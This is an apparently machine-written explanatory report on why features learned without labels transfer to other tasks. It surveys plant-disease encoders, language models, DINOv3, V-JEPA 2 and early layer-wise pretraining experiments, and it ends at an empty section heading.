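# Why features learned without labels are useful for other tasks, and why no theory fully explains it

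## What does it mean for a network to learn useful features without labels?

Representation learning is a set of methods for training a neural network, from examples, to turn raw input such as text or photographs into numbers that make later tasks easier. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower some measure of error. In supervised learning, people supply the right answers. For example, they label each photograph of a leaf "rust" or "healthy", and the error measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. But a network can also train on text, images or video that nobody has labelled, and engineers then use it for tasks it wasn't trained to do. Modern language models and many image systems are first trained this way. The practice works well, but nobody has fully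 explained why.

### Hand-designed and learned features

A representation is a list of numbers that a network computes from an input, and later steps use it in place of the raw input. A feature is a property of the input that the representation encodes, such as whether a leaf has brown spots. A feature often corresponds to one direction in the space of representations.

People used to choose features by hand. *A Novel Feature Selection Strategy Based on Salp Swarm Algorithm* describes how experts on plant disease looked at sick leaves and decided which aspects of colour, texture and shape a program should measure. *Improved Vision-Based Detection of Strawberry Diseases Using a Deep Neural Network* names several general-purpose measurements from computer vision, including the histogram of oriented gradients, which records the directions of edges in each small patch of a picture. A classifier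 then learned to sort images by these measurements. It could not use anything the designer had not thought to measure, such as yellowing along the veins.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, regarded the need for all this labour as a weakness of the learning algorithms of the time, which could not extract the relevant information from raw data. They proposed learning representations that make it easier to build classifiers and other predictors. Under this definition, a representation is good or bad for particular later tasks, so "useful features" means little until someone names those tasks.

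### From uncaptioned photographs to plant disease

In *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2026) trained a network from scratch on about 1.1 million photographs of plants from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post pictures of wildlife. The photographs cover 4,271 species, but the training did not use the species names. The network's encoder, the part that turns an input into its representation, takes in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which is about 150,000 numbers at three colour values per pixel, and outputs a list of roughly a thousand numbers.

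This first, long phase of training is called pretraining, and the quantity it minimises is the pretraining objective. The training program made several altered versions of each photograph, using changes such as cropping, rotation and colour shifts. Each version is a view, and two views of the same photograph form a positive pair. The objective uses no information about disease. It is low when the encoder gives the two views in a positive pair nearly the same representation. A further term guards against collapse, in which the encoder gives every photograph the same representation.

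After pretraining, people use the learned features for another task, called the downstream task, which here involves identifying plant diseases. The encoder had trained on no disease labels, and Moummad and colleagues kept it fixed while testing it on PlantVillage, a collection of leaf photographs in 38 classes. They classified 68.0% of new photographs correctly with one labelled photograph per class, and 86.6% with five. Guessing would get under 3%. On PlantDoc, a harder set with 27 classes, they classified 31.2% and 49.0% correctly. Many of these classes combine a crop with a disease, so part of the score comes from telling one crop from another.

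Transfer is the gain on a downstream task that comes from pretraining on other data. Its size depends a good deal on the pretraining data. When the encoder was pretrained with the same method on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, the one-example scores were only 57.3% on PlantVillage and 23.5% on PlantDoc.

### How to test a representation

The scores above measure how well photographs can be classified from a few labelled examples. Moummad and colleagues averaged the representations of the labelled photographs in each class and assigned every new photograph to the class with the nearest average. Other versions of the test train a small classifier, or adjust the whole network, on the same few labels. The averaging version works only if photographs of the same disease already have similar representations.

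A linear probe usually needs more labels but is only slightly more complicated. We freeze the encoder and train only a linear classifier on top of it. If h is the representation of a photograph, the probe computes a score w·h + b for each disease and picks the disease with the highest score. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant. A weighted sum can do very little by itself, so if the probe does well, the encoder must already represent the relevant distinction in a simple form. A bad result is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing from h or may be there in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

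Fine-tuning also updates the encoder's weights on the labelled data, so the result reflects both the pretrained features and whatever training on the labels added.

*A100* (Das, Afreen and colleagues, 2026) applied all of these tests to one plant encoder. The task was to sort photographs of five crops into 44 disease classes, with 41,595 labelled photographs for training and 5,200 for testing. The encoder started from existing weights trained on ImageNet-12K, a set of labelled general photographs, and was then pretrained further on 3 million unlabelled agricultural photographs, so it did not learn wholly without labels. The paper also tested the same network without the further pretraining, and the difference in results shows what the unlabelled photographs added.

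| Test on 44 disease classes | With the unlabelled photographs | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all labels | 99.02% | 99.00% |
| Linear probe | 96.76% | 95.79% |
| Fine-tuning on 1% of labels (about 9.5 per class) | 86.10% | 83.90% |

After fine-tuning on all the labels, the two encoders' scores differ by only one photograph out of 5,200. They differ by about 50 photographs under the linear probe, and by about 114 when there are only 418 labels to learn from. Fine-tuning on many labels can make up for mediocre pretrained features, so a high score after full fine-tuning is weak evidence that pretraining produced good ones.

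### "Unsupervised" and "self-supervised"

"Unsupervised" and "self-supervised" both describe learning without human labels. "Unsupervised" is the broader word and covers any learning from inputs alone, including plain clustering. In self-supervised learning, the data itself supplies a prediction target. For example, a model might predict a word hidden from a sentence, with the hidden word as the right answer. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2021) treats self-supervised learning as a special case of unsupervised learning. Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra, in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), wanted to drop the older word "unsupervised" altogether. They called it misleading because these methods get far more feedback in training than ordinary supervised learning does. The disagreement is about what counts as supervision; nobody disputes that these methods use no annotators and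 get a great deal of feedback.

The made-up exercise that supplies the feedback often goes by the name of pretext task, as in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023). Most current exercises belong to one of three families:

- Predicting missing words: the network gives a probability to every word that might fill a gap in a text, so that in a sentence about a chase across the savanna "lion" should score higher than "cat".
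- Matching two views: a joint-embedding method trains an encoder to give compatible representations to two altered versions of the same example.
- Filling in hidden parts: the network predicts the missing patches of an image, or the missing stretch of a video, from what remains visible.

The families mix. The objective that Moummad and colleagues used matches views and also fills in hidden patches.

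### The puzzle

Write x for an input, here a photograph, and y for its label, here the disease. Photographs and diseases occur together with some joint probability, which splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) describes which photographs occur and how often. The factor p(y | x) describes which disease goes with a given photograph. Pretraining chooses the encoder's weights θ to minimise an average over photographs alone,

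L(θ) = average of ℓ(θ, x) over x drawn from p(x),

where ℓ is the error that the objective assigns to one photograph. There is no y in this formula. The downstream task, on the other hand, depends on p(y | x).

Pretraining therefore yields the same encoder whatever the labels turn out to be. Suppose two laboratories have identical photographs. One labels each photograph with the disease it shows, and the other labels each by tossing a coin. L is the same function in both laboratories, so if they run the same training program, they get the same weights. The features may be excellent for predicting the disease, but they cannot help predict the coin tosses. So any explanation of why pretraining succeeds must include some assumption about p(y | x) as well as the objective.

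In the *Representation Learning* chapter of *Deep Learning* (2016), Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville describe two extremes. If the inputs are spread uniformly, unlabelled examples contain no information about how the labels depend on the inputs. If the inputs fall into well-separated clumps, one for each label, a model of the input distribution can find the clumps without labels, and one labelled example per clump is then enough to label every input.

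People who train a network often know something about y, and they can use that knowledge when choosing x and ℓ. Moummad and colleagues chose plant images and the alterations to apply to them. These alterations matter because the objective rewards an encoder for discarding whatever the alterations change. In a small trial that scored encoders on telling the 4,271 species apart, the team's preferred alterations gave 10.35% accuracy. Adding greyscale conversion lowered this to 9.83%, and adding blur lowered it to 8.76%. Greyscale conversion removes colour and blur removes fine texture, both of which help to identify plants.

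### Ten clusters and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tasks

A small example shows how many tasks the missing assumption must rule out. Suppose 1,000 photographs fall into 10 clusters of 100 each, and pretraining works perfectly, so the encoder's output identifies each photograph's cluster. A two-class task labels each photograph 0 or 1, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tasks, a number with 302 digits. Only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of them give all the photographs in each cluster the same label.

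For those 1,024 tasks the cluster feature is ideal, since one labelled photograph from each cluster settles the other 990. Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, proved a general version. They divide the inputs into K equivalence classes and consider every task whose labels are constant within each class. An encoder is then ideal for linear probes exactly when it meets these conditions:

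- all members of a class get the same representation;
- a linear classifier can tell the classes apart;
- the representations span at least K − 1 dimensions (nine, for ten clusters).

With such an encoder, the worst expected error after n randomly drawn labelled examples is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. If the classes are equally common, this is the chance that none of the n examples came from the same class as the photograph being classified. With ten classes, it is 35% after 10 labels, 12% after 20 and 0.5% after 50. Coarser classes make K smaller, which reduces the number of labels needed, but this only helps if no class combines photographs that the task has to tell apart.

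For a task drawn at random from all 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the best way to use the cluster feature is to give each cluster its majority label, which fits about 54% of the photographs. The four points above one half are due to chance, because the labels of any 999 photographs carry no information about the label of the remaining one. Even if we count a task as suitable when up to a tenth of the photographs differ from their cluster's majority label, the cluster feature suits fewer than 2⁴⁸⁰ tasks, which is less than one in 2⁵²⁰.

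This is a small-scale version of the no-free-lunch theorem. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives a form of the theorem in which no classifier beats random guessing on new points, averaged over all possible ways of labelling them.

If the same photographs are sorted into ten groups by the last digit of their file names, a feature that encodes the digit suits exactly 2¹⁰ tasks, as many as the cluster feature does. The count therefore gives no reason to prefer visual clusters to file names. People prefer the clusters because they want to know about diseases, not last digits. Whether pretraining succeeds depends on how the tasks people care about relate to the structure of the data.

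*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that the labels in real tasks have structure. Nearly all labellings in the no-free-lunch average are incompressible, meaning that no description of them is much shorter than the full list of labels. (In the example, a task that respects the clusters needs 10 bits once the clusters are known, and a typical task needs about 1,000.) Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets, and for most datasets the labels shrank far below the length that random labels would require. This rules out the coin-tossing technician, but it does not yet explain transfer, because a labelling can be simple and still ignore the clusters. For example, whether the pixel values of a photograph add up to an even number is a short rule, but the cluster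 feature is useless for predicting it.

Bengio and colleagues suggested that the labels people want follow the structure that pretraining finds because humans named categories that already stood out as clusters in what they perceived, and most machine-learning tasks involve predicting those names. They also hypothesised that some of the factors that explain p(X) explain much of Y as well. Both ideas are plausible, but Bengio and colleagues proposed them as assumptions to build into learning algorithms and did not derive them.

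*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) offers a more specific condition. If x causes y, then p(x) should contain no information about p(y | x), and unlabelled data should be of no use for estimating it. If y causes x, the two can be connected. Plant disease seems to fall on the favourable side, since the infection produces the spots. (It is less clear what to say when y is whatever an annotator wrote down after looking at the picture.)

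Learned features can omit even a cause that plainly shapes the data. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a robot whose visual features came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from a compact representation. The autoencoder was trained to minimize the average squared error over pixels. A ping-pong ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out added almost nothing to the error, and the encoder left it out, although the robot's task was to handle the ball. The same robot handled baseballs well because they are larger and affect the error more.

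## How well do these features work in text, images and video?

Starting in 2018, pretraining without labels became the standard approach in language processing. For images and video, it took several more years to match training on labels or captions, and it still does worse on some tests.

### Text

Before 2018, researchers built most of the leading language systems one task at a time, from labelled examples and often with an architecture designed for that task. In June 2018 OpenAI released GPT-1, a network with 117 million weights, pretrained to predict the next word in a collection of unpublished books. OpenAI then fine-tuned the network for each task, with little change to the architecture. GPT-1 scored 72.8 on GLUE, a combined test of several language tasks, where the previous record was 68.9. It raised the best score on one GLUE task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, from 35.0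 to 45.4. Accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short story rose by 8.9 points.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) followed in October. The team pretrained a network to fill in words hidden from a text, so that it could use the words on both sides of the gap. They then added one output layer per task and fine-tuned the whole network, setting new records on eleven tasks and raising the GLUE score to 80.5. On SQuAD, where a system has to find the answer to a question in a passage, BERT scored 93.2 out of 100 for overlap with the human answers, 1.5 points above the previous best. It beat the previous best by 5.1 points on a harder version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer.

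These scores were all measured after fine-tuning, so like the results from the fully fine-tuned plant encoders, they don't isolate the effect of the pretrained features. They do show that one pretrained network could replace a set of networks built for specific tasks. According to *Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, by 2021 pretrained models led on a broad range of text tasks, while vision researchers had not yet agreed on a benchmark for transfer.

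Nearly all language systems now start from a network pretrained on text. Developers usually train it further on example conversations, on human ratings of its answers and on problems whose answers a program can check. A finished assistant's test score reflects all of this training, so it is hard to say how much of the score comes from pretraining.

One remedy is to test the same network before and after the later training, but the difference in scores is hard to interpret. A network straight from pretraining continues text, so it may follow an exam question with another exam question and lose marks even if its representation contains the answer. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt helps with this. But a higher score after later training could still mean either that the network gained a new skill or that it only uses an old one more reliably.

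Researchers working on images can mostly avoid the problem by freezing the encoders they want to compare and using the same later training for each.

### Thirteen image encoders on 40 tasks

Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020), in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, compared 13 self-supervised encoders with one trained on labels. All 14 had the same architecture, with 23.5 million weights, and had trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. (The team downloaded the finished encoders, so the length of training and the alterations to the photographs differed between them.)

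On ImageNet, a linear classifier scored 77.2% with the supervised encoder and 75.3% with the best self-supervised one. On 11 other recognition datasets, the best self-supervised encoder did better, averaging 78.9% under a linear probe against 73.8% for the supervised one. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap to one point, 85.6% against 84.6%.

With few labels, the supervised encoder was often better. In one test, Ericsson and colleagues drew five classes at a time, with 20 labelled photographs each, and classified new photographs by the nearest class average, as Moummad and colleagues did. On a dataset of car models, the supervised encoder scored 82.7% and the best self-supervised one 71.0%. When the linear probe was trained on the same dataset with all the classes and labels, it had scored 58.6% with self-supervised features and 44.9% with supervised ones. So which features are better depends on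 the test, even for the same set of photographs. This is probably because training on labels pulls photographs of the same category together, which helps a nearest-average classifier, while a linear probe with plenty of labels can use less prominent distinctions in the representation.

In the same study, an encoder's ImageNet score predicted its score on recognition with many labels quite well. The relation was weaker for object detection and for tasks that need an answer at every pixel, and it disappeared on photographs of skin lesions. MoCo-v1 scored highest on the lesion photographs, with 53.8% in the five-class test, although its ImageNet score of 60.6% was the second lowest of the 13 encoders. SwAV had the highest ImageNet score but scored 47.1% on the lesion test. PCL-v1 was the best encoder for semantic segmentation (assigning a category to every pixel), although it had the worst average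 under the linear probe.

Ericsson and colleagues concluded that no universal pretrained encoder existed yet. When they reconstructed photographs from the features, the supervised encoder gave much cleaner colours than the self-supervised ones. They suspected that the cause was the colour distortion self-supervised methods apply to training images. This fits Moummad and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell when they added greyscale conversion.

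### DINOv3 and encoders trained on captions

By 2025 the main alternatives to self-supervised image encoders were encoders trained on images with captions. CLIP, the best-known method, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get matching representations. Captions cost much less than hand labels because the web is full of them, but they are still descriptions written by people.

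In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) pretrained an encoder with 7 billion weights on about 1.7 billion images without captions. It learned to match views and fill in hidden patches. They then froze the encoder and compared it with its predecessor, DINOv2, and with two strong encoders trained on captions, SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder. The first five rows of the table use linear classifiers or regressions, and the last row ranks images by how similar their representations are.

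| Test on frozen features | DINOv3 | DINOv2 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories, % correct | 88.4 | 87.3 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet), % correct | 79.0 | 66.4 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| Species (iNaturalist 2021), % correct | 89.8 | 86.1 | 82.7 | 87.0 |
| Category of each pixel (ADE20k), overlap score | 55.9 | 49.5 | 42.7 | 38.9 |
| Distance to each pixel (NYUv2), error in metres | 0.309 | 0.372 | 0.494 | 0.590 |
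| Finding the same museum artwork (Met), precision score | 55.4 | 44.6 | 13.9 | 10.6 |

The overlap score for segmentation is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the area covered by at least one of them, averaged over categories.

Encoders trained on captions are still slightly better at naming the main object in a picture. They are much worse at locating things, judging how far away they are, and recognizing whether two pictures show the same artwork. That seems reasonable, since a caption describes a picture as a whole and seldom mentions the outline of a chair or its distance from the camera. DINOv3 has several times as many weights as the other encoders in the table, but size can't fully explain the results, because DINOv2, with about 1.1 billion weights, also beats both caption-trained encoders on the last three tests.

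Siméoni and colleagues also built complete systems on top of the frozen encoder. For object detection, they trained only 100 million further weights and scored 66.1 on COCO, a standard test. The best rival scored 66.0, and its developers had fine-tuned the whole network. On ADE20k their system scored 63.0, equal to the best earlier result. A linear layer on the same features scores 55.9, so about seven points came from adding a decoder with 927 million weights, two more labelled datasets and higher-resolution input images, rather than from the features alone.

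Longer pretraining did not always help. In models with more than about 300 million weights, the features of individual patches got worse as training went on, while the representation of the whole image kept improving. The ImageNet score did not show this decline. Siméoni and colleagues had to add a training phase that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier copy of the network.

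A smaller model has since beaten DINOv3 on some of these tests. In *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) pretrained LingBot-Vision, which has about 1.1 billion weights, on 161 million images. The network is also trained to predict where the boundaries between surfaces run in hidden patches. The distance error on NYUv2 fell to 0.296 metres. On ADE20k the model scored 53.5, below DINOv3.

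A smaller trial in the same paper gives better evidence about the objective, because the data and the network's size stayed the same. A linear probe estimated distance to within a factor of 1.25 for 81.4% of pixels without the boundary target and 84.4% with it, while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. When Fu and colleagues hid the boundary patches but left out the boundary target, the figure was 81.2%. The features therefore improved at estimating distance only when training included a target that resembled that task.

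### The same images with and without captions

Encoders such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 differ in their training data as well as their objectives. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two series of encoders, with 1 to 7 billion weights, on the same 2 billion web images from a collection assembled for CLIP. The CLIP series learned from the images and their captions, while the other series, Web-DINO, learned from the images alone using the DINOv2 method.

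They tested the encoders on questions about pictures. For each encoder, they trained a small adapter to feed the encoder's output to a language model, then fine-tuned the adapter and the language model on questions with answers. The encoder stayed frozen throughout. The 16 benchmarks cover general questions, questions that need outside knowledge, questions about position and other visual detail, and questions about charts and text in images.

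CLIP mostly stopped improving at 3 billion weights. Web-DINO continued to improve and had the higher average from 5 billion on. It was weaker on text in images. At 2 billion weights, it scored 26.8 on charts and text, compared with 36.1 for CLIP. Fan and colleagues suspected that the encoder had seen too little text, so they trained it again on only the 1.3% of images that show charts, tables or documents, repeating them to keep the amount of training equal. Its score on charts and text rose to 40.4, above CLIP's, and its overall average rose from 50.8 to 53.7, although its score on general questions fell by about two points.

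This is good evidence that an encoder can learn to represent writing without captions. But language still played a part, because the team used a model trained on images and text to pick out the 1.3%. And the language model learned to answer the questions from labelled examples.

Training on captions still has some advantages. SigLIP 2 averaged 62.0 on the same questions and the best Web-DINO averaged 59.9, though SigLIP 2 had trained on 45 billion examples and Web-DINO on 8 billion. An encoder trained on captions also comes with a matching text encoder, so it can sort pictures into typed-in categories without any labelled pictures. Web-DINO needs further training to connect its features to words.

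### Video: recognising actions

V-JEPA 2 is a video encoder that learns by predicting the representation of hidden parts of a clip. Its largest version has about a billion weights. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) pretrained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. To test it, they froze it and trained a four-layer transformer classifier on its output, which is much more powerful than a linear probe.

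The main test of motion for V-JEPA 2 was Something-Something v2, a set of short clips of people handling objects. The labels describe what happens, such as pushing something from left to right, so a single frame is rarely enough to identify the action. V-JEPA 2 labeled 77.3% of the clips correctly in its high-resolution version and 75.3% in the standard one. The best encoder trained mainly with text, InternVideo2, got 69.7%.

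Models trained with captions also do better on tasks where appearance is enough to determine the answer. On COIN, a set of instructional videos, the Perception Encoder scored 95.3%, while V-JEPA 2, which was trained without captions, scored 91.1%. On ImageNet, SigLIP 2 scored 88.0% and V-JEPA 2 scored 85.1%.

Assran and colleagues reported a very large gap in motion recognition between V-JEPA 2 and image encoders. Most of that gap disappeared when Siméoni and colleagues ran the same benchmark. Both groups used a four-layer classifier and averaged over six crops of each clip.

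| % correct on Something-Something v2 | Assran and colleagues | Siméoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, standard resolution in the first column | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| Perception Encoder | 55.4 | 70.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 49.9 | 70.2 |
| DINOv2 | 50.7 | 68.4 |

V-JEPA 2 scored almost the same in both papers, but the image encoders scored 15 to 20 points higher in one than in the other. An image encoder processes each frame separately, so the classifier has to detect motion by comparing frames, and how well this works depends on details of the set-up. V-JEPA 2 beat the image encoders both times, but its lead over DINOv2 was 25 points in one laboratory and 7 in the other, so such differences shouldn't be read as a property of the features alone.

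V-JEPA 2 had been among the best encoders at recognising motion, but in the comparison by Fu and colleagues it was among the worst at identifying what was where. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) changed the objective so that the visible parts of a clip contribute to the error as well as the hidden ones, and applied it at several depths of the network. The Something-Something score barely changed, from 77.3% to 77.7%, but the features of individual patches improved much more. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, the overlap score on ADE20k rose from 24.4 for V-JEPA 2 to 47.8 for a V-JEPA 2.1 encoder of the same size, and the distance error on NYUv2 fell from 0.642 to 0.350 metres.

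### Video: anticipating actions and moving a robot

Assran and colleagues also tested whether the features help to predict what a person will do next. Epic-Kitchens-100 contains 100 hours of cooking filmed from the cook's point of view. The system receives a clip that stops one second before an action begins and must predict the action from 3,568 possible labels. The score is how often the right label is among the system's top five predictions, averaged over kinds of action. With a classifier on top of the frozen network, V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7. The previous best system, which used a language model and had 8 billion weights, scored 27.6. V-JEPA 2.1 raised the record slightly, to 40.8. Accuracy drops when the system has to predict more than one second ahead, and all the footage comes from kitchens.

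For the robot experiments, Assran and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the recorded positions of the arm. The recordings carried no information about the task or whether the robot had succeeded. The second network learned to predict how the representation of the scene changes when the arm makes a given movement. Planning then works like this:

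1. The encoder computes representations of the current camera picture and of a picture of the goal.
2. The program tries out many possible movements and predicts the representation that each would lead to.
3. It picks the movement whose predicted result is closest to the goal, carries out that movement, takes a new picture and starts again.

The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training video, with ten trials per task in each. The arm reached a target position every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It moved a cup to a new place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a competing system trained to imitate recorded robot movements, moved the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%.

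These are impressive results for an encoder that learned from internet video, but the test conditions made the tasks somewhat easier. For the moving tasks, the system got pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the final goal. The team also tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so a difference of ten percentage points is two trials. Octo differs from V-JEPA 2 in its data, its training and its way of choosing movements, so its low scores don't show how much the video features contributed. The comparison with V-JEPA 2.1 is more informative because that model is a successor from the same line of work. Mur-Labadia and colleagues report that grasping success rose by 20 percentage points with the newer model.

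### How close the pretraining data is to the test

A high score on a benchmark is weaker evidence of transfer when the pretraining data is related to that benchmark, as it often is. The pretraining videos for V-JEPA 2 include clips from Something-Something v2 and Kinetics, without their labels. Assran and colleagues also selected YouTube scenes that resembled the training clips of those two datasets and of COIN and Epic-Kitchens. In a trial with a smaller encoder, this selection raised the average score by 1.4 points over unselected YouTube video. Fu and colleagues collected web images similar to those in a list of datasets that includes ADE20k and NYUv2, and later tested their model on those two.

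Choosing the data this way is fair, because the labels stayed out of pretraining and Assran and colleagues checked that no test videos were in the YouTube pool. It also makes sense for anyone who wants an encoder for a known purpose. But it means the downstream tasks were less unfamiliar than the phrase "tasks the training never mentioned" suggests. Two of the motion tests, Diving-48 and Jester, were not among the datasets that guided the selection of YouTube scenes. V-JEPA 2 beat InternVideo2 by 3.8 points on Diving-48 and 0.8 on Jester, though it beat its predecessor, V-JEPA, by only 2.3 and 0.1 points. So its skill with motion extends at least to other everyday footage.

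Features learned from unlabelled video may not work as well on surgical footage. *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026) compared how well encoders could divide videos of eye operations into stages, pairing each with the same network to follow the sequence over time. The two larger DINOv3 encoders beat a video network trained with labels in all five rounds of testing. V-JEPA 2, the only encoder trained on video without labels, did poorly. A plausible cause, according to the paper, is that surgical footage differs from general internet video.

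## Does pretraining supply useful features or only better starting weights?

A pretrained network differs from an untrained one only in the values of its weights, and fine-tuning then changes those values. If the fine-tuned network does well, it may be because the pretrained weights compute features that suit the downstream task. Or the weights may help training regardless of the features they compute, for instance because they have the right magnitude. Researchers first argued about this when deep networks were hard to train.

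### Pretraining one layer at a time

*Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* reports that before 2006, networks with many layers generally performed no better than networks with one or two, and often performed worse. It suggests that this was because training from random weights can get stuck near poor solutions.

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, got around this by training the layers in sequence:

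1. Train the first layer, without labels, to model the input images.
2. Freeze that layer and pass every image through it, which gives a new list of numbers for each image.
3. Train the next layer on those lists in the same way, and continue upwards.

The network received labels only at the top layer, and a slower procedure then adjusted all the weights together. The finished network had three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights. It misclassified 1.25% of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The best networks trained in the ordinary way, without special knowledge of images, misclassified 1.5%.

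### The experiments of Erhan and colleagues

In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues trained networks with one to five hidden layers on the 60,000 MNIST training images, starting some from random weights and pretraining others one layer at a time. Pretraining used the same images without their labels, so it added no new data. In one version, they set some of each layer's inputs to zero and trained the layer to restore them. They repeated the main comparisons with up to 400 random starts because earlier studies had used only a handful.

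With pretraining, test error fell steadily as networks grew from one hidden layer to four. Without it, error rose after two layers, and the team could not train five-layer networks.

Pretraining might help for three reasons. The simplest is that it makes the weights larger, and larger weights are easier to train from. The second is an optimisation effect, in which case pretrained networks would reach a lower error on the training images. The third is a regularisation effect, in which case they would do better on new images without fitting the training images any better.

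To test the first explanation, Erhan and colleagues recorded the distribution of pretrained weights in each layer and drew new random weights from it. The new weights had the right sizes but none of the relationships between weights that pretraining had produced.

| Starting weights | Test error, 1 hidden layer | Test error, 2 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 1.81% | 1.77% |
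| Random weights with the pretrained distribution | 1.94% | 1.69% |
| Pretrained weights | 1.41% | 1.37% |

Pretraining lowered the error by 0.40 points with both one and two layers. Matching the distribution raised it slightly with one layer and lowered it by 0.08 points with two, a change within the variation between runs.

The other two explanations make different predictions about training error. When Erhan and colleagues compared networks at the same training error, the pretrained ones consistently did better on test images. They also compared networks whose top layer was limited to 20 units, so that this layer could not fit the training images by itself. The pretrained networks ended with a higher training error and a lower test error than the others, as expected if pretraining acts as a regulariser. An earlier experiment with the same limit had seemed to favour optimisation, because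 the pretrained networks reached a lower training error, but training had been stopped early.

Pretraining also made small networks worse, which is hard to explain if it only helps optimisation. A small layer can represent only the main ways the images vary, and these may not be the ones that distinguish a 4 from a 9.

Erhan and colleagues described the effect as a prior, meaning a preference for some solutions over others before training sees any labels. Divide the possible weights θ into regions R₁, R₂ and so on, such that training from anywhere in a region ends at the same solution. If pretraining lands in region R_k with probability π_k, and the region has volume v_k, the prior is

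P(θ) = π_k / v_k for θ in R_k.

Random starting weights give a prior of the same form but with different probabilities. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a real network, and the team offered the formula only as an illustration.

An ordinary regulariser helps less as data accumulates, but with a practically unlimited supply of distorted digits, pretrained networks kept their lead through millions of labelled examples. On the 10 million examples used for training, a one-layer pretrained network also had a lower error than one without pretraining. This is an optimisation effect. Erhan and colleagues proposed that early training determines which region of parameter space a network ends up in, and that later examples rarely move it out.

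They still favoured regularisation as the overall explanation, but the kind they described depends on features. They wrote that pretraining can help only as far as learning p(x) helps with learning p(y | x), which is the condition from the first section of this report. The pictures of the learned features support this reading, since the first layer looked almost the same after 7.5 million fine-tuning updates. The main limitation is that the evidence comes from small images and types of network that few people use now.

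### Why vision researchers stopped pretraining this way

Within a few years, deep networks were training well from random weights. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) attributes this to careful scaling of those weights, better optimisation methods and convolutional architectures, which apply the same small filters across an image. Pretraining was no longer necessary for the best results, but the paper's review of other experiments found that it still helped both optimisation and generalisation.

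Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014), in *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*, measured how the benefit of pretraining without labels depends on the number of labels available later. They pretrained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With 100 labelled images per category, pretraining raised accuracy by 4.09 points. With all 5,000 per category labelled, it lowered accuracy by 0.67 points. That loss may not mean much, because pretraining with all the labels raised accuracy by 0.9 points when they also shifted the training images slightly. Either way, pretraining without labels offered little benefit when there were many labelled images.

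Vision researchers continued to pretrain with labels, usually on ImageNet. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) questioned whether object detectors needed this pretraining. They trained the same detector on COCO from ImageNet weights and from random weights. After the usual 180,000 training steps, the detector trained from scratch scored 36.8 on the standard precision measure, against 40.3 for the pretrained one. After 540,000 steps, it had caught up. They then reduced the number of training images.

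| COCO training images | With ImageNet pretraining | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

For the smaller sets, He and colleagues chose training settings to suit the pretrained detector. Choosing them to suit the detector without pretraining raised its score on 1,000 images only from 3.5 to 5.4.

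These results refuted the common belief that a detector needs pretraining to reach the highest accuracy, but they don't show that pretrained features are useless. Kaiming He and colleagues point out that a detector trained from scratch has to learn edges and textures that pretraining would have supplied, and that its longer training takes about as much computation as pretraining and fine-tuning together. With 1,000 training images, the detector trained from scratch fitted them as well as the pretrained one but did much worse on new images. Erhan and colleagues had called this pattern regularisation.

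PASCAL VOC was also an exception among larger datasets. With about 15,000 training images, the detector trained from scratch scored 77.6, against 82.7 for the pretrained one, and did not catch up with longer training. Kaiming He and colleagues suspected this was because PASCAL VOC pictures contain fewer objects.

The experiment tested only features learned from ImageNet's category labels, which carry little information about where objects are in an image. It therefore doesn't show how much a detector gains from self-supervised features such as DINOv3's.

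### Shuffled images

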